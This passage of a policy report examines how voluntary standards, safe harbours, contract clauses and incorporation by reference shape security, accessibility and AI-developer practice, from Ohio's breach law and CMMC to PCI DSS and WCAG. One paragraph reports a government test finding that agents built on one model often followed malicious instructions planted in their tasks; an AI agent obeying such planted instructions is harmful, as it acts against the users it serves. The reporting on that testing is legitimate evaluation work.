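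NIST is also revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST has released a preliminary draft of a profile that extends its separate Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft is voluntary, but KPMG thinks regulators may use it as a benchmark for diligence.

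NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models itself. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on running automated benchmark tests. A test result like DeepSeek's is much better evidence about a model than its developer's statement of following the framework.

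### What a company has to prove

Ohio's law shows how a safe harbour works. Suppose that hackers steal customer records from a retailer:

1. Before the theft, the retailer must have written a security programme based on a framework that the law lists, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the NIST controls that defence contracts impose.
2. Customers sue, arguing that careless security caused the breach.
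3. The retailer raises the defence. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims*, it must have maintained and complied with its programme at the time of the breach, and the programme must reasonably conform to the framework.
4. If the retailer proves this, it defeats the customers' tort claims, which are claims for wrongs such as negligence. As Troutman Pepper (2021) explain, the defence doesn't extend to other kinds of claim, so customers could still sue for breach of contract.

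The words "complied with" matter, because a retailer that wrote a good programme and ignored it should lose. Other laws ask for different proof and offer different rewards:

| Law | What the company must show | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, in force since November 2018 | It was following a suitable programme when the breach happened | A complete defence to tort claims over the breach |
| Federal health-data amendment, January 2021 | It had recognised security practices in place for the previous 12 months | Possibly a smaller fine or a shorter audit |
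| Colorado's AI act of 2024, since replaced | It found and cured the violation, and otherwise complied with NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent | A defence against the state attorney general, but not against anyone else |
| Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026 | It discovered the violation itself, in some cases while substantially complying with a NIST profile or another recognised framework | No liability to the state |

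The health-data amendment offers the least certain reward. *Evaluating Medical IoT (MIoT) Device Security using NISTIR-8228 Expectations* (2021) explains that the health department must consider a company's security practices when it investigates, but only as one factor. The department said in 2022 that a company must show it had used a practice actively and consistently throughout the period, and that documenting that it had adopted the practice was not enough.

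### Why the Texas defence is worth little to a developer

Under the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a company that finds a violation through an internal review can claim a defence only if it complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The profile is a 2024 supplement that applies NIST's AI framework to 12 risks of generative models. A company that learns of the violation from a user's complaint or from red-teaming can claim the defence without following any framework.

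Most companies should never need the defence. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. A company that fixes it in that time and sends a written statement with supporting documents avoids the lawsuit. A violation that can't be fixed carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000. In the toy model, real testing costs $5 million, so the defence would have to save a developer from 25 maximum penalties to cover that cost. A court might count a separate violation for each person affected, which would make the defence more valuable.

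The law's prohibitions also have little to do with severe risks. Those that bind private developers mostly concern intentional misconduct, such as building a system to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide. A developer that carelessly released a model able to help someone build a weapon would apparently violate none of them, so it would not need the defence.

Another weakness is that a company must comply with the "most recent version" of the profile. Ohio gives companies a year to adapt when a framework changes, but Texas specifies no such period. NIST, a federal agency, can therefore change what a Texas defence requires, possibly on the White House's instructions. If NIST removed misinformation from the profile, for example, a developer could stop working on that risk and keep the defence.

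### Colorado's defence disappeared

Colorado had written a stricter version of this defense. To qualify under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a company had to cure the violation as well as discover it, and had to comply with a framework no matter how it discovered the violation. The bill explicitly put the burden of proof on the company.

The governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before companies were due to start complying with the original law. The new law contains no defence for following NIST's framework. It requires companies to tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, such as a job or a loan, and to offer human review of bad outcomes where commercially reasonable. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that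 the legislature also dropped the duty of reasonable care and the requirement to run a risk-management programme. Without those duties, companies had much less need for a defence based on following a framework.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. The state was still revising its rules in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least another 12 months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

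Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to cure a violation, whether or not they follow a framework. From January 2028 the attorney general must report how many cure periods the office offered and how many companies failed to cure the violation in time. Those figures should give researchers some idea of how companies respond to a warning. But the legislature budgeted for less than half of one extra employee to implement the law, so a low number of warnings may not mean that companies are complying.

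### What the evidence can and can't tell us

People have doubted since these laws were introduced whether they give companies enough incentive to improve their security. Chartable's *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, a summary of a white paper by two Ohio law schools, lists as an open question whether the defence would "actually convince companies to enhance their cybersecurity programs". Lawyers quoted in Hudgins's *As States Offer Data Breach 'Safe Harbors,' Not All Companies Are Receptive* (2021) expected some companies to ignore the defence because qualifying for it was burdensome.

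The closest evidence comes from laws that require companies to tell people when their data has been lost. Some states exempt companies that had encrypted the data, which is a safe harbour for one specific precaution. Miller and Tucker (2011) found that hospitals in those states were more likely to adopt encryption, but that encryption was not associated with fewer publicised data losses. Losses through insider fraud and missing equipment rose. A reward can apparently get organisations to buy a particular product without reducing the number of incidents. NIST's frameworks are much less specific than "encrypt the data", so I expect them to have a weaker effect on practice.

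The notification laws themselves seem to have done little. Vaaler (2024) found them ineffective after comparing changes in states that had passed one with changes in states that hadn't.

Researchers could study safe harbours in the same way, since states adopted them in different years. Small local businesses would make a better sample than national companies, because Ohio's defence covers only claims in an Ohio court or under Ohio law. A national company's security would also depend on the lawsuits it expected elsewhere.

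### One framework with two statuses

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has been voluntary for industry since 2014, and a 2017 executive order required federal agencies to use it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has looked at both groups.

In 2022, GAO reported that federal agencies had not determined how widely companies used the framework in most of the 16 critical sectors, which include energy and water. The agencies had done so in three sectors, taken first steps in four, and done nothing in the other nine. GAO had earlier interviewed 12 organisations, which described improvements such as identifying risks better. But GAO had selected organisations that already used the framework, so their answers are weak evidence about industry as a whole.

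GAO's figures for federal agencies are more complete and rather discouraging. In 2019 it checked 23 agencies for basic practices in managing cybersecurity risk. Twenty-two had put an executive in charge, but 16 lacked a complete risk strategy and 11 lacked a complete process for assessing risks across the agency. Appointing an executive is the easiest of these steps to take and to show an auditor. For the 2020 fiscal year, inspectors general rated the security programmes of only seven of 23 agencies as effective.

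These figures can't show whether the order improved security, because industry has no matching figures and agencies already had other legal duties. The clearer difference is that outsiders can learn more about agencies' security than about companies'. Agencies undergo an evaluation every year, so Congress knows that many of them fall short. In most sectors, the government can't tell whether companies are doing better or worse than agencies.

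### Standards in court without a safe harbour

A voluntary standard can affect a lawsuit even if no statute mentions it. In a negligence case, the person suing must show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this caused the harm. Lawyers on both sides can use a published standard as evidence of what reasonable care involves.

Evidence of industry custom or of NIST's recommendations doesn't settle whether a developer was negligent. The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost coal barges in a storm. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but the court still held these owners responsible. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire industry might have "unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. By the same reasoning, an AI developer can't escape liability merely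 by showing that its competitors also skipped a test. Departing from a NIST recommendation doesn't prove negligence either, since the developer may have used a better method.

Breaking a legal rule is more serious because in most states it counts as negligence in itself if the legislature meant the rule to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm and the defendant has no accepted excuse. For example, a statute might require developers to test whether their models could help hackers, to protect the public from cyberattacks. If a developer skipped the test and criminals used its model to attack a hospital, the hospital wouldn't need to argue that a careful developer would have tested. It would still have to prove that skipping the test led to the attack, which could be difficult.

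A developer that follows NIST's framework therefore has useful evidence to show a jury even without a safe harbour. A safe harbour adds certainty because proof of compliance can then end the claim, rather than being one piece of evidence among many. The value of that certainty depends on how likely the developer is to be sued. It also depends on how much doubt there is about whether the developer qualifies, and there is plenty when a framework sets no threshold for compliance.

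### Can a company buy the defence with documents?

Critics say that safe harbours protect companies at the expense of the people they harm. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* objects that Ohio lets companies avoid compensating victims and encourages a race to the bottom. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a similar bill in 2024, writing in his veto letter that protecting companies for substantial compliance "incentivizes doing the minimum" (quoted in Radey Law, 2024). The bill's sponsor replied in Florida Trend's *Liability Protection* that full compliance is nearly impossible, partly because the standards change so often. A defence that required full compliance would attract nobody, but if the framework is flexible, a company could comply "substantially" with a minimal programme.

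Supporters can answer that documents alone shouldn't be enough. Blank Rome's *Ohio's Data Protection Act* says the company must prove its programme meets every requirement. At a trial, the victims' lawyers could demand internal emails, question the security staff and call an expert to explain what the company failed to do, which is a much tougher check than the average regulator's review of a file. In Utah, the defence also depends on the company's conduct. Risk & Insurance's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Laws Expand Across Six States, Offering Legal Protection* says a company loses the defence if it doesn't respond to known threats within a reasonable time.

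However, most data-breach lawsuits settle or end before trial, so this check rarely happens. A company with a plausible set of documents may be able to settle for less. Judges could also come to accept the documents too readily, as Edelman and colleagues found they did with employers' grievance procedures. Under the Texas law, victims can't sue, so enforcement depends on whether the attorney general's office has the staff and expertise to question a developer's account of its own testing.

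## Do suppliers follow a standard because a contract requires it?

Suppliers readily sign contracts that require a security standard, but many then meet only part of it. The best-documented case is the US defence industry, where suppliers promised for years to meet 110 security requirements and the Pentagon mostly took their word for it. Businesses that accept payment cards face regular checks under their contracts, and many still let some required precautions lapse.

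### How a clause binds a supplier

The buyer names a standard in its call for bids, and a supplier that wants the work states that it meets the standard or will by a stated date. Because a contract binds only the company that signed it, large buyers often require their suppliers to put the same requirement in their subcontracts.

Suppliers to the US government can face a harsher penalty than lost payment or a cancelled contract. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly bills the government for money it isn't owed can be liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. If payment depends on meeting a security standard, a supplier that sends an invoice knowing it falls short can be making a false claim. A dishonest supplier also risks being sued by its own employees, who can bring a case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

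### The Pentagon takes suppliers' word

NIST's Special Publication 800-171 lists 110 requirements for protecting government data that is sensitive but not classified, such as technical drawings. The Pentagon wrote them into its contracts in 2016 and gave suppliers until the end of 2017 to comply. After that it relied on suppliers' own statements that they complied, as the Department of Defense (2024) acknowledged in *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program*, although a government assessment centre checked some companies. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that suppliers weren't implementing the requirements consistently, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

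From late 2020, the department required each supplier to score itself and report the result. A supplier starts at 110 and loses one, three or five points for most unmet requirements, depending on how serious the gap is. The lowest possible score is −203. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the supplier also reports the date by which it expects to reach 110.

The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) rates confidence in these scores as "Low" because suppliers generate them. According to PubKGroup, the department said that there would be no passing score. A supplier could therefore report a poor score without automatically losing its eligibility, though it might reasonably fear that the buyer would prefer a competitor with a better score.

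There is little official evidence on the gap between claimed and assessed compliance, and GAO's history of the programme gives no average gap. An expert quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Where the Pentagon's CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* said government assessors would typically score a supplier 100 to 150 points lower than the high score it gave itself. That would be a third to a half of the scale, but the expert was arguing for outside assessment and gave no data. Assessors may also visit suppliers they already doubt, so even an accurate average for assessed companies could overstate the gap among other suppliers.

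### A score of 104 that should have been −142

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts software company, worked for the Army and the Air Force under contracts that required all 110 controls. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142.

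MORSECORP's score and the consultant's differ by 246 points on a 313-point scale. MORSECORP deducted six points for unmet requirements, while the consultant deducted 252, about four-fifths of all the points a supplier can lose. For three years before it reported its score, MORSECORP also lacked a complete written security plan, which its contracts required. Self-attestation can therefore require even less than paper compliance, since a supplier can sign the statement without writing the documents behind it.

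MORSECORP left the score of 104 in the government's database for another 11 months. Its head of security, Kevin Berich, sued under the False Claims Act in January 2023, according to Foley & Lardner (2025). The government served a subpoena that March, and the company corrected its score in June. It settled in 2025 for $4.6 million, of which Berich received $851,000. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls this the first settlement based on a supplier's failure to update its score after a lower outside assessment.

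In the toy model, an insider like Berich raises q, the chance that somebody can tell whether a supplier's practice matches its paperwork. A head of security knows which controls exist without waiting for an inspection. But few suppliers have paid for misstating their security. The settlement was only the ninth under a cyber-fraud initiative the Department of Justice began in 2021, and the two largest were about $11 million each, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025).

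A rough calculation shows that the average threat was weak. Suppose each of the nine settlements had cost $11 million and only 20,000 of the Pentagon's roughly 200,000 suppliers were at risk. Over three and a half years, that averages about $1,400 a year per supplier at risk. The department estimates that a security assessment costs from about $4,000 to $118,000, not including any fixes. A supplier that considered only the average penalty would have had little reason to spend that money, though one with an unhappy head of security who might report it faced a much greater risk.

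### Outside certification, suspended before it became routine

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme (CMMC) in 2020 to check whether suppliers were meeting requirements they had already accepted. After complaints about cost and complexity, it settled on three levels:

- Level 1 covers basic contract information. The supplier assesses itself every year against 15 requirements.
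- Level 2 covers the sensitive data described above and all 110 requirements. Some suppliers may assess themselves, but those with defence-related data need an assessment by an accredited outside organisation every three years.
- Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most critical data, and government assessors do the checking.

The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. The second phase, due a year later, would have generally required outside certificates for the relevant contracts. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the second phase and began a review. It told contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from new solicitations and existing contracts, according to Byte Back (2026). Defense One's *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review* (2026) said the department had "essentially ended"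 the programme.

The department mainly argued that the programme was "structurally incompatible" with its need to expand the defence industry quickly, as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026). About three-quarters of its suppliers are small businesses, and some might give up defence work rather than pay for an assessment. Assessors were also in short supply. By December 2025 the accreditation body, the Cyber AB, had authorised 92 assessment organisations. If only a tenth of the Pentagon's suppliers needed a certificate every three years, each organisation would have had to complete more than 70 assessments a year. GAO had warned in March 2026 that the department had no documented plan for this risk.

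Many suppliers welcomed the suspension. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received over 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that more than half supported the suspension. Unsurprisingly, the respondents included companies that would have had to pay. The Cyber AB replied that self-attestation had already failed and that nothing can substitute for an outside check. It also has an interest, because it oversees the assessors, but the MORSECORP case supports its complaint about self-attestation.

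The programme ended too early to show how routine certification would have affected security. The nearest evidence is a 2026 survey reported by MeriTalk, in which 63% of suppliers that had undergone an outside assessment said they passed first time. Nearly all had hired help to prepare. These suppliers were presumably keener or better prepared than most, since they were assessed before most companies needed to be, yet more than a third didn't report passing at the first attempt. Their preparation suggests that an approaching inspection gets companies to do work that a signature doesn't, although the survey can't show how much of that work went into security rather than documentation.

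Suppliers must still meet the 110 requirements, assess themselves and post their scores. Government assessors will continue to check selected companies, according to DoD CIO, the department's information technology office. For now, though, the Pentagon is again relying largely on self-assessment, which its inspector general found inadequate in 2019. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) warns suppliers that they can still face fraud claims despite the suspension. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the reform task force outlined short- and medium-term steps for the programme in October.

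### Payment cards: a private contract with regular checks

The payment card industry enforces its security standard, PCI DSS, through contracts, without a government. Card companies such as Visa require banks to make sure that the businesses they serve follow the standard, and the banks put that duty in their contracts with those businesses. A business that doesn't comply can face financial charges or lose the ability to take cards. The PCI Security Standards Council writes the standard but doesn't enforce it, according to its *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018).

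Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security assessments, has published compliance figures since 2010. Most come from interim checks a few months before a company's annual assessment. A company counts as fully compliant only if it has every applicable control in place.

Verizon's *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment* reports that only 20% of companies passed an interim PCI compliance check in 2014. The share rose to 48.4% in 2015 and 55.4% in 2016, then fell to 52.5% in 2017, according to PYMNTS's *Verizon*. Verizon's *Payment security compliance declines* (2019) reports a further fall to about a third, and its *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020) reports 27.9%. In 2023 the share was at most 47.6%, the proportion that met the requirement to test security regularly, according to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security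 Report* (2024).

The sample consists of Verizon's customers and changes each year, so the rises and falls may partly reflect which companies hired Verizon. But after many years of contractual enforcement, many companies still don't fully comply. Verizon's explanation is that some companies attend to their controls only as the annual assessment approaches and then let them lapse, which it calls "fire and forget". A company that was compliant when an assessor signed its annual certificate may therefore not be compliant six months later. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, made a similar complaint about CMMC's reliance on assessments at a single point in time.

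The 2023 figures also allow a direct comparison of policies with the work they govern:

| Area | Companies with the required policies | Companies that fully met a related practical requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Network security | 96.9% | 76.9% (setting up firewalls and routers) |
| Secure settings | 96.9% | 72.3% (keeping an inventory of systems) |
| Stored card data | 95.4% | 86.2% (managing encryption keys) |

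Almost every company had the policies, but noticeably fewer kept up the ongoing work. An inventory of systems is also a document, but unlike a policy, it has to be updated whenever somebody adds a server. The gap varies by requirement. In the same year, 90.5% of companies fully met the requirement to encrypt card data in transit, perhaps because a company can build encryption into its payment system once but has to repeat security testing. Verizon's main percentages for 2023 are all consistent with a sample of just 63 companies, so differences of a few points mean little.

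Verizon investigated nearly 300 payment card breaches between 2010 and 2016 and found that none of the breached companies fully complied with the standard at the time, according to its *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017). Two years later, it still hadn't investigated a breach at a compliant company, and one of its executives concluded that compliance works.

The association is too strong to be chance. If compliance made no difference and a fifth of companies were compliant, about 60 of the 300 breached companies should have been. But the comparison is unfair to the breached companies, because investigators who know that thieves got in will search harder for a missing control than an assessor on a routine visit, and with a standard this long they will usually find one. The *Verizon PCI DSS compliance study* (2010) had a more modest and believable result, that breached companies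 were 50% less likely to be compliant than others. Even that doesn't show that the contract prevented breaches, since careful companies would probably have had better security anyway.

### The software form that lasted less than two years

The US government also tried self-attestation for software. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to get a signed statement from software producers that they followed certain secure development practices from a NIST framework. The practices included protecting the systems on which programmers build the software and checking it for vulnerabilities before release. The government approved a common form for these statements in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

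On 23 January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget withdrew the government-wide software attestation requirement (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). Agencies may still use the attestation form but don't have to (Morrison Foerster, *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026), and they can set their own requirements. The office said the old policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and ignored insecure hardware.

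It also called the process "unproven", which is fair, because there seems to be no published comparison of software producers' practices before and after they signed. The complaint about the burden is less convincing. Steve Lipner, who directs the software industry group SAFECode, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that his group hadn't found the form especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the underlying framework anyway. If he is right, the form changed little at good companies, and its value depended on its effect on weaker ones, which could either improve their practices or sign without improving them and hope that nobody checked.

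### What federal buyers ask of AI developers

Federal purchasing rules for AI mostly require contract terms and documents. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. Agencies must also avoid becoming dependent on a single supplier.

A second memorandum, issued in December 2025, carries out an executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI". It requires large language models to follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must give agencies an acceptable use policy, a description of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The memorandum also directs agencies to make compliance a condition of payment, so a developer that knowingly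 failed to comply could be liable under the False Claims Act.

That threat is hard to assess because "ideological neutrality" is much vaguer than a list of 110 security controls. A court could find that MORSECORP's email host lacked a required protection, but it would have more trouble deciding whether a model's answer about immigration was neutral. Neither memorandum sets a level of dangerous capability above which an agency must refuse to buy a model.

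There is little sign yet that these clauses have changed developers' safety practices. The largest developers already published usage policies and descriptions of their models, so they could satisfy much of the December memorandum with existing documents. Government demand does affect products, though. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of its model Claude for national security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material. The customers wanted this change, and no safety standard required it.

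### The Pentagon against Anthropic's usage limits

A powerful buyer can also press a developer to drop a safety measure. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to change its terms in February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

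The label has much more force than a cancelled contract. A buyer can normally withhold only its own money, but the label let the Pentagon also affect what its suppliers bought. According to MeriTalk, after the first court rulings in April, defence contractors couldn't use Claude in their Pentagon work, though they could use it elsewhere, and other government agencies could still work with Anthropic.

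Anthropic argues that the label was retaliation for its refusal to provide technology for the two uses, as Berg (2026) reports in *Anthropic Slams Hegseth's Security Risk Label At DC Circ*. The Pentagon could have bought a different model if it disliked the terms. The Pentagon argues that Hegseth acted well within the discretion Congress gave him, according to Law360's *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ*. It also doesn't want the maker of a model the military depends on to decide which lawful operations the model may support, or to be able to alter the model later.

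Both arguments have had some success in court, because the government relied on two statutes and Anthropic had to challenge them separately. Anthropic's brief (2026) sets out the split:

- In California, a district judge blocked one designation in March 2026. The judge rejected as "Orwellian" the idea that the statute allowed the government to brand an American company a potential adversary in this way, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026). In August the court found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).
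- In Washington, Anthropic challenged the other designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, which Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The appeals court declined to suspend it in April, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

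In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority in Washington held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (quoted in Krumins, 2026). According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning could also apply to most other developers, since they update their models and can restrict how customers use them. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

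Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its revenue comes from other customers. A small developer that depended on the Pentagon would have found refusing much harder. The Pentagon could also turn to competitors, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of Trump's order, saying that it kept similar limits. A developer's usage limits are only contract terms it offers, so a large enough customer can try to bargain them away. If Congress had prohibited the two uses by statute, the Pentagon couldn't have demanded them in a contract, and Anthropic wouldn't have risked its business by refusing.

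## What changes when a private standard is written into law by reference?

When a law incorporates a private standard by reference, one dated edition becomes compulsory, and later editions aren't binding until the government amends the law. The effect on behaviour is less clear. The best measurements come from web accessibility, where US government websites have far fewer detectable faults than commercial ones, but most of the busiest federal pages still don't fully meet the standard.

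### How a standard becomes American law

A US agency that wants to incorporate a standard needs approval from the Director of the Federal Register, whose office publishes federal rules. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires the agency to state the standard's title, date and edition, tell readers that the standard is a requirement, and say where they can get a copy. The regulation doesn't reproduce the standard's text. Approval covers only the named edition, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018). To adopt a newer edition, the agency must amend its regulation, according to Counsel Stack's *1 CFR · General Provisions*.

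Suppose a regulation incorporates the 2026 edition of a test for dangerous capabilities, and the standards body publishes a better test in 2027. Developers must still run the 2026 test. They may also run the new one, but it wouldn't satisfy the law by itself.

Freezing the text keeps a private committee from changing the law without public notice. But in an old notice, the Office of the Federal Register complained that standards bodies had revised much of the incorporated material and that agencies were enforcing later editions without updating their rules. It proposed cancelling all existing approvals for incorporation and making agencies reapply.

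Federal policy encourages incorporation. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical, and an agency that writes its own must explain why. OMB Circular A-119 implements this policy. Incorporation saves the government the cost of drafting and gives it the industry's expertise, but someone else wrote the text, and wrote it for voluntary use.

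### One text with several statuses

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) set out how to make websites usable by people with disabilities. For example, images need written descriptions that software can read aloud to blind visitors, and text must stand out from its background. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), an international standards body, writes the guidelines and publishes them for free. They have three levels of strictness, and laws usually require the middle one, AA.

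| Websites | Status of WCAG | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Most private sites | Recommended | The latest is 2.2 (2023) |
| US federal agencies | Incorporated by reference under Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act | 2.0 (2008) |
| US state and local governments | Incorporated by reference, with deadlines in 2027 and 2028 | 2.1 (2018) |
| EU public bodies | Part of a European standard that supports a 2016 directive | 2.1 (2018) |

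Ignoring the guidelines in the first row can be risky even where no law names them, because American businesses can face discrimination lawsuits over inaccessible websites, and the EU has required many consumer services to be accessible since June 2025. The European standard in the last row differs from an incorporated standard because EU law normally allows other ways to show compliance.

### How accessible are the websites?

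Federal agencies report their own Section 508 accessibility results to the General Services Administration (GSA). In the 2025 fiscal year, 37% of their most-viewed public web pages and documents conformed, as did 41% of intranet pages and 45% of public videos, according to FedScoop's *Government tech largely falls short on accessibility requirements, GSA finds*. A year earlier, the figures were 23% for top public websites and 20% for intranet pages, according to Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA’s latest Section 508 assessment*. The apparent improvement isn't reliable, because fewer agencies responded in 2025 and GSA changed the assessment.

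Section 508 has bound agencies for more than two decades, yet many still can't say how well they comply. About half don't routinely test their technology, according to GSA's *Executive Summary*. GSA's *Accessibility Conformance Outcomes* puts average conformance at 1.96 on a five-point scale, using data from 60 agencies. Agencies that tested a larger share of their technology tended to report lower conformance, so an agency can look better by testing less.

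EU countries must monitor public websites and report to the European Commission every three years, according to the National Disability Authority's *Summary of Ireland's Monitoring 2022-2024*. In Austria, the Research Promotion Agency (FFG) found that 39% of the websites it examined in depth met fewer than half of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) criteria in 2022, compared with 9% in 2024. No site met every criterion, according to FFG's *Development 2022 to 2024*. The guidelines had the same legal status throughout, so a change in status can't explain the improvement. Regular monitoring might explain it, or the agency may have examined better sites in 2024.

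These government figures can't be compared because GSA counts items that fully conform, while Austria's headline figure counts sites that fail badly. Measures also differ within the EU. AMA's *Report on the 2022/24 Monitoring Period*, which covers 657 Portuguese websites, gives average rates of non-compliance.

A fairer comparison comes from WebAIM, a nonprofit that runs the same automated test on the home pages of the world's million most popular websites each year. WebAIM (2025) found an average of 51 errors per page, with large differences between groups:

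| Home pages | Average detected errors, 2025 |
|---|---|
| .gov addresses (US governments) | 19.6 |
| .edu addresses (mostly US universities) | 23.6 |
| .com addresses | 49.8 |
| Government sites worldwide | 37.2 |
| Personal finance | 37.7 |
| Charities and other nonprofits | 40.0 |
| Shopping | 71.2 |

American government pages had about 60% fewer accessibility errors than .com pages. In 2026, the overall average rose to 56.1 errors per page (WebAIM, *Tolerating Inaccessibility*), while the .gov average fell slightly to 18.5 (QualityLogic, *Accessibility Industry Update*, 2026).

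Legal status probably explains some of that gap, but not all of it. Government pages rarely carry advertisements, and WebAIM found that pages using almost any popular advertising network had more errors. Worldwide, government sites did only slightly better than charities, most of which face weaker accessibility rules, and about the same as personal finance sites. This suggests a site's purpose matters a great deal. The .gov figure also mixes federal agencies, which Section 508 already binds, with cities and states whose deadlines haven't arrived.

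There is no good separate measure for state and local governments. North Country Now's *Many big-city websites still have accessibility barriers as 2027 deadline nears* (2026) reports on a study by Clym, which sells compliance services, but one survey of big cities can't show what the rule has changed.

### What an automated test misses

WebAIM's test detected failures on 97.8% of home pages in 2019 and 95.9% in 2026, according to figures Ott collected in *This Still Not for Everyone*. The true rate must be higher, because software can catch only some failures. It can detect that an image has no description but can't reliably check whether a description is accurate.

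A website could therefore pass parts of the test without helping anyone. In WebAIM's 2025 survey, 13.4% of the images that had descriptions had questionable ones, such as the word "image" or a file name. The presence of accessibility code was also an unreliable sign of accessibility. Pages using ARIA, a type of code meant to help screen readers, averaged 57 errors, while pages without it averaged 27. WebAIM cautions that ARIA didn't necessarily cause the errors, since pages that use it tend to be more complex.

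Manual checks are better at finding such problems, but they cost more and cover fewer sites. A regulator could use automated tests to find the worst sites and then have people with disabilities try a random sample of the rest.

### A deadline that moved four days before it arrived

The Department of Justice's 2024 rule gave state and local governments with at least 50,000 residents until 24 April 2026 to follow WCAG 2.1. On 20 April 2026 the department postponed that deadline to 26 April 2027. Smaller governments and special districts, such as water authorities, now have until 26 April 2028. In late November, Nordqvist (2026), in *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software*, still gave the 2027 and 2028 deadlines and noted that the rule also covers websites and apps that suppliers provide for governments.

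The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) says the department had overestimated how many staff these governments had and how far technology, including generative AI, could automate the repairs. One education association warned that the original dates could push schools into "rapid, procedural box-checking". Disability and accessibility organisations opposed any delay, and one pointed out that the rule had already been considered for 14 years.

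The department estimated that waiting a year would save $2.8 billion over ten years. Its table shows that about $1.7 billion of this comes from one year fewer of running costs in that period. Residents with disabilities would lose a year of the access those costs pay for, and the department couldn't quantify that loss.

The prospect of private lawsuits helped persuade the department to delay the rule before anyone could sue under it. Incorporation had turned voluntary guidelines into a rule that individuals could sue a government for breaking, so the department couldn't relieve governments just by promising not to enforce it.

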